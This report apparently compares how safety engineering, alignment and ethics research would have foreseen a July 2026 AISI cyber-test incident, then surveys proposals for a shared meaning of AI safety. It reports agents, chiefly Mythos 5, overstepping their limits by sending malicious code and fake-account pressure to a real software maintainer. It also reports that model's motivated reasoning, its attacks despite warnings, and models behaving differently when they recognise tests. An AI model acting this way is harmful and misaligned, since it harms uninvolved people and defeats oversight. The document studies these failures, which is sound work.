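In late July 2026, AISI was running a routine test of how well AI agents can attack computer networks. An *agent* here is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

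In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour and have found no evidence of resulting harm.

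AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the model's conduct on 23 October, both intended to explain what had happened. The analysis below of what the three communities' methods would have flagged beforehand is this report's own, not a finding of either organisation.

### What an engineer would have flagged

A safety engineer could have objected to the set-up without knowing anything about the model's goals. The hazard was an agent with hacking skills, a connection to other people's computers, and nobody watching in real time. One of Leveson's control diagrams would have shown almost no feedback from this test. AISI says it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

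The hazard was also foreseeable. On 21 July, a week before the alarm, AISI had published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. Every model studied had tried to cheat some of the time, and AISI wrote that one attempt could have succeeded if the institute's systems had been less secure.

AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also gave the agents no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one. In engineering terms, the institute had removed the usual protective device, the filter, and was relying on the model's good behaviour as the safety function, much as the maker of the Therac-25 had relied on its software.

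Specialists disagreed about how serious the lapse was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running. Hobbhahn has a point about realism, because a test without internet access would show less of what a human attacker could do with the model, but monitoring would not have made the test less realistic.

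An engineer might still have underestimated the danger. It is debatable whether malicious code on a stranger's computer counts as harm under Guide 51. An analyst who expected trouble would probably have thought of stray network traffic before a campaign of fake accounts. AISI itself writes that it did not anticipate the extent or severity of what the agents did.

### What an alignment researcher would have flagged

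An alignment researcher would have asked whether the model would stay within its limits when the task was hard and nobody was watching. Such tests existed, but AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which contrasts them with tests of what a model can do, calls them "still nascent". In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for models that would sabotage safety research in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and found no confirmed case. Their test covered a different kind of misconduct, so it could not have warned of this one.

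After the incident, the institute's researchers built the missing test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the real internet. Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers inserted into that summary as many as 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it direct questions.

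With about four facts added, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 facts, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

The difference between its answers and its actions matters for anyone who tests a model by asking it questions. A questionnaire on ethics would have shown that Mythos 5 knew the right answer. The last result also shows how much AISI's missing instruction might have mattered, because one explicit rule stopped most of the attacks. As a protective device, though, the rule was poor. Three failures in 25 is 12%, and even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a function that rarely has to act to fail on fewer than 10% of demands. (With so few trials, the true rate could be well above or below 12%.)

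When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers also have such files. Every clearly invalid reason they recorded favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic had similarly found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in some separate incidents in its own tests. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company described the conduct in AISI's test as severe.

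To find out how common the problem was, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
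| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

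The two zeros may understate the risk. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an obstacle blocked it, so it might have continued in an easier setting or with more skill. Opus 5.5 stopped for better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models also recognised that the exercise was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be too high. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. An engineer could not take a failure rate for a safety case from this table.

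The alignment community's reply to its critics is strongest here, because this component may well have behaved differently under test. Khlaaf's objection also applies. AISI had asked the agents to solve a challenge and had not forbidden them to involve outsiders, so anyone who checked only whether Mythos 5 pursued its assigned goal would have found that it did, with great persistence. AISI (2026) now defines alignment as acting reliably as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given", but this definition still barely covers limits that nobody thought to give.

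AISI also writes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is what an engineer would conclude. The model's behavior matters more outside the laboratory, because a company that uses an agent to answer customers or install software cannot isolate it from everyone it might hurt.

### What an ethicist would have flagged

A fairness audit would have found nothing, because there were no decisions about different groups to compare. The ethics community's questions about consent and accountability would have been more useful: who outside the institute the test could affect, whether they had agreed to it, and who would answer to them if it went wrong.

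Researchers had a precedent from 2020, when two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of Linux, the free operating system, without asking them, to find out whether reviewers would notice. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects because it examined a process. When the project became widely known in April 2021, a senior Linux developer banned contributions from the whole university, and the researchers withdrew their paper. Anybody who remembered this would have known that software maintainers object to being experimented on. But AISI never planned to involve maintainers, so a reviewer would first have had to realise that an agent with internet access might contact strangers, which an ethicist could easily have missed without help from the other two communities.

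An impact assessment like the one in the EU's AI Act would have covered which people the system was likely to affect and how they could complain. If AISI had listed "users of public software sites", it would have needed a plan for warning them and a person responsible for doing it. Instead, AISI worked out its response afterwards. It told GitHub, which hosted the project. It also helped remove what the agent had left behind and, with GitHub's help, notified the users the agent had contacted.

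The incident also fits Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands". Anthropic trained the model, while AISI opened the internet connection, switched off the filters and misconfigured the task in some runs, so each could point to the other's contribution. According to The Record, the incident and similar ones at AI companies have raised questions about liability and disclosure. In its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely.

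Lazar and Nelson's question applies to AISI's earlier judgement that the risk of open internet access was acceptable, since much of that risk fell on people who had no part in the judgement. The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. It also admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, including that of a maintainer who did not know there was a test.

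## Proposals for a shared meaning

No single community's methods would have caught everything that went wrong in the July 2026 test. Researchers had already spent several years proposing ways to bring the three kinds of work together. Some want a single definition of AI safety, others want joint projects without a shared definition, and a third group thinks separate work should keep separate names.

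### Any research that reduces harm

In the simplest definition, from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They expect many researchers would agree if asked, but say the field often works with a narrower idea.

Their method is *conceptual engineering*, in which philosophers ask what meaning of a word would serve people best, instead of recording how people already use it. Their two criteria are that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that adopting it should help reduce harm from AI.

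They reject two narrower conceptions. One limits AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems. They reply that most technical research consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text that contained both. Limiting AI safety in this way also encourages gatekeeping, because two teams could run almost the same experiment and only the team that promised lessons about future systems would get credit for safety research.

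Under the other conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude research that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, or proposals to license companies that train very large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own definition of AI safety is broad, but it would still exclude objections about legitimacy, such as a defendant's objection that a private company has no right to influence a sentence, even if its software never makes the sentence worse. It would also exclude the claim that courts owe defendants an explanation whether or not it prevents harm, research on benefits such as improved political representation through AI, and justice for people already harmed.

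The definition is less useful for setting priorities. A funder can use it to decide which projects are eligible, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the funder should then choose among them by merit. Suppose a foundation can pay either for an audit that would spare 1,000 people a wrongly refused loan, or for research with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. Multiplying that chance by the world's population gives about 8,000 lives. But the chance is a guess, and if it is really one in a billion, the figure falls to eight. The definition doesn't help the foundation improve the guess or weigh refused loans against deaths. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophes will turn out to have no more merit than other work, but they offer no calculation.

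Their argument from the second criterion has a related weakness. They imagine three research communities, one for each conception, and assume that the community using their definition picks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent. That community would do well, but mainly because of this rule. A funder could use the same rule to choose between a field that studies only catastrophes and one that studies only discrimination, as health ministries do with heart disease and cancer.

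A new definition may also change little in practice. *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches To Safety*, a 2025 review by William D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, defines the field by harm in the same way, but its abstract lists approaches that an alignment researcher could also have listed: instilling human values in AI, overseeing systems more capable than their designers, interpreting models, and corrigibility.

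Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* defends a broad meaning of "AI safety" on the grounds that very little published safety research is about extinction. About two thirds of the papers it surveyed proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk.

### Testing the model, its users and society

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, start from Leveson's system safety. They argue that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe by testing its parts, because the context decides whether a capability causes harm. They therefore propose tests at three layers, which they illustrate with misinformation:

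- **Capability:** how often does the model produce false statements?
- **Human interaction:** do people believe them? The answer depends on who is using the product and whether it labels AI-made material clearly.
- **Systemic impact:** do the false statements damage public knowledge or trust in the media? That depends partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts.

The model's developer would be mainly responsible for the first layer, and the company that builds an application would be mainly responsible for the second. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study the third. To apply the same layers to the hospital algorithm, an analyst would compare its scores with patients' health, then examine how doctors used the scores, then look at who received care across the health system.

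Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind present their framework as one that both ethics and safety researchers can use. The harms they list range from image generators that mostly draw nurses as women to code for breaking into government computers. They argue that generative AI is bringing the two fields' concerns together because the same systems now raise both.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite this proposal as an example of treating AI safety as engineering, and object that it excludes other methods. That seems unfair, because although Weidinger and colleagues were inspired by engineering, they also recommend public participation and long studies of how people use AI in daily life.

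The list of harms has a more serious gap. It includes cyberattacks and dangerous information but omits the alignment community's central worry, which is a system that pursues a goal of its own or resists correction. The framework could probably cover this risk too. Testers could check whether a model deceives people, whether its overseers notice, and whether anyone has the authority and the means to shut it down.

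Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, so they suggest imagining likely uses and testing the riskiest first. They also warn that some tests could hurt the people they are meant to protect, for instance by recording users' ethnicity or sexual orientation. Test results also can't establish what counts as "safe enough". They want legitimate institutions to set that threshold with the participation of the people affected, which leaves open Lazar and Nelson's question about who decides.

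An earlier survey of existing tests found too few that looked at users or society. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, by Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, returned to the subject at the 2024 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), so a paper with "safety" in its title reached an audience of ethics researchers.

### Sharing problems instead of worldviews

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't ask the communities to agree on a definition. They describe four ways in which ethics and safety researchers can deal with each other:

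1. In *radical confrontation*, people try to discredit the other side.
2. In *disengagement*, they avoid its arguments, often in the name of neutrality.
3. In *compartmentalized coexistence*, they share a conference or a project but divide the work so that they never have to discuss their differences.
4. In *critical bridging*, they work together on a problem and state openly where they disagree.

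Confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and show who gets to decide what counts as serious research, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away. Coexistence is more polite, but it can leave problems that belong to both fields unexamined. The 2023 SafeAI workshop came close to coexistence, with one panel on alignment and another on industrial systems.

Bridging AI ethics and AI safety can mean connecting their communities, reconciling their worldviews or working on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for working on shared problems. Two researchers who disagree about how much future generations matter can still both study how to find out what people want from an AI system. Each field also has methods that the other rarely or never uses. Ethics researchers often invite the people affected to help design a system, which safety researchers almost never do.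 Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that a language model writes down, a method that did not appear in the ethics papers.

The fields use some of the same tools for different purposes. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to re-express data in another form, often a simpler one. Ethics researchers use autoencoders to look for bias inside a model, and safety researchers use them to look for concepts that people can understand, so a team could do both on the same model.

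The summaries of the two fields' papers have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making all scientific prose sound similar.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show where people could cooperate, but they did not compare joint projects with separate ones, so their evidence doesn't show that cooperation produces better results. They also set aside cases in which the two sides want incompatible things, such as police face recognition. A joint project to equalise its error rates would suit people who want accurate searches, but those who want a ban would have to give up their main demand before the work began. They concede that confrontation may be better when compromise would only help companies look responsible.

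### More than two camps

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) think the picture of two camps is part of the problem. In the stereotype, one side cares about present injustice and blames companies, while the other cares about extinction and trusts technical solutions. People disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release their models openly, and how much control anyone has over the technology's direction. For example, someone can expect very powerful AI soon and still worry most about the power of the companies that own it.

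They also list groups that fit neither camp, including open-source developers, computer-security specialists and "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster. They fear that if people's opinions match their group's too closely, AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change and Covid-19 did. One remedy they suggest is for people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. They also recommend testing disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did with the claim about distraction.

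The philosopher John Rawls distinguished a shared *concept*, such as justice, from people's different *conceptions* of what it requires. Bristow and colleagues suggest treating AI safety in the same way. A critic could then reject the idea that humanity's future depends on building general intelligence and still want a better account of safe AI.

Roytburg and Miller's map of co-authorship partly supports Bristow and colleagues. The two-camp picture describes whom individuals write with fairly well but what they study poorly. Bristow and colleagues also acknowledge one deep difference, about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Many of the other disputes, including those over money and urgency, follow from it. Their list of groups also leaves out safety engineers.

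Some critics reject bridging altogether. Bristow and colleagues mention them but withhold the references because the subject is so sensitive. Emily Bender makes a related objection in a post that OODA Loop republished. She argues that calling the dispute a "schism" is ahistorical because the word implies that the two groups were once a whole. The separate origins of their workshops mostly support her. This is a good argument against talk of reuniting the groups, but they can still work on the same problem without a shared past.

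### Separate words for separate work

The first argument for separate terms is precision. If a company says it spent $100 million on "AI safety", the money could have gone to brake controllers, fairness audits, filters for rude language or research on deceptive models. Separate terms would make the claim easier to check.

The proposals would also separate properties that can vary independently, such as safety and morality. *Safe AI and moral AI* argues that an AI can avoid harming people without having moral principles, as a chess program does. An AI with moral principles could also be dangerous, since it might sacrifice a few people to help many if its moral theory permitted that.

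Members of each community have their own reasons to want a separate name. If discrimination were treated as one more safety risk, an engineer's "risk owner" could accept some of it as tolerable, such as the excess illness that remained after the trial repair of the hospital algorithm. People who regard equal treatment as a right would object.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano worried that companies would present extremely cautious, inoffensive chatbots as alignment's main success, and that people frustrated by them would turn against alignment itself. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper agrees with this prediction but denies that work on existential risk is separate from work on present systems.

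*Alignment and safety part one* describes something similar happening to the word "safety" in American politics. The post argues that the Trump administration and technology interests have associated AI safety with "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. The association was easier to make because early efforts to make language models safe had concentrated on racial and gender bias.

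Engineers are divided over a shared meaning for "safety". Psychologists use "concept creep" to describe how ideas about harm spread to new and milder cases. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces a similar expansion of "safety" to include, for example, mental wellbeing. It finds both benefits and costs, and takes no position on whether the change is progress. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham et al., 2025) describes growing pressure on system safety to look beyond physical harm to the ways AI reinforces systemic harms. But *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) says that quick and lasting progress is unlikely without a shared understanding, and proposes a comprehensive definition.

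Both sides of this debate worry about *safetywashing*, in which a company presents work as safety when it does little to make anything safer. Under a broad label, a company can choose the easiest harm to fix and advertise the result as "safe AI". In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared language models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general ability. Many of the scores rose with ability, so a company could release a more capable model and describe the higher scores as progress on safety.

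Harding and Kirk-Giannini blame the narrow label instead. If safety means preventing future catastrophes, a company can talk about it constantly while resisting rules for the products it sells today. Both arguments are plausible, since a narrow label makes it easy to overlook the harms it leaves out, and a broad one makes it hard to tell which harms a company has dealt with. Under either label, a claim is harder to fake if it specifies the harm, the people at risk and the intended use. Engineers already have to make such claims in a safety case.

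Using separate terms is also risky, because a government or company can drop one subject and keep the other. Britain did this in 2025, when it changed "safety" to the narrower "security" in its institute's name and ruled out work on bias. Some faults also fit more than one term. A pedestrian detector that misses children more often than adults is both dangerous and unfair, and two teams with different titles could each leave the problem to the other.

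### A safety lead for AI agents

Some researchers already work across these lines but have not settled on a name for what they do. *Spring Bridge on AI* (2025), an issue of the US National Academy of Engineering's magazine *The Bridge*, includes a call for a science of evaluating generative AI. Weidinger co-wrote it with others, including Raji and Margaret Mitchell from the ethics community.

A November 2026 experiment combines the communities' ideas more closely. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that behave well alone also behave well in teams. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and all the agents used its Claude models.

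In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program sent everyone else home.

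The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and 5 points or less with another two.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. In her book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how an organisation can fail. The agents behaved similarly. Members of a team were less likely to test the finished program, or to fix it when they noticed it would miss sick patients.

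The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after the adjustment |
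|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Most of the benefit of having a lead disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the role worked by getting somebody to look for problems and fix them. The document, in which the manager set out what safety required, seems instead to have made each agent more cautious. Only the lead and the document together helped reliably across models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to think about safety.

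Safety engineers would recognise the remedy. The official inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster recommended that NASA set up a safety office with direct authority, reporting to the head of the agency. Diffusion of responsibility also resembles Nissenbaum's problem of "many hands".

The evidence is stronger for the remedy than for the explanation. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The lead and document together brought the team close to the single agent's result on four of the five models, but diffusion of responsibility clearly explained the gap on only one. Another Claude model judged whether the agents had tested the program or ignored a problem, and it may have misjudged some cases. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend repeating the work with other companies' models.

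The study also uses a narrow measure of safety. A program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score, at four times the permitted cost. The score is an overall rate, so it does not show whether the program missed women or old people more often. The researchers could have checked this, because the records included age and gender.
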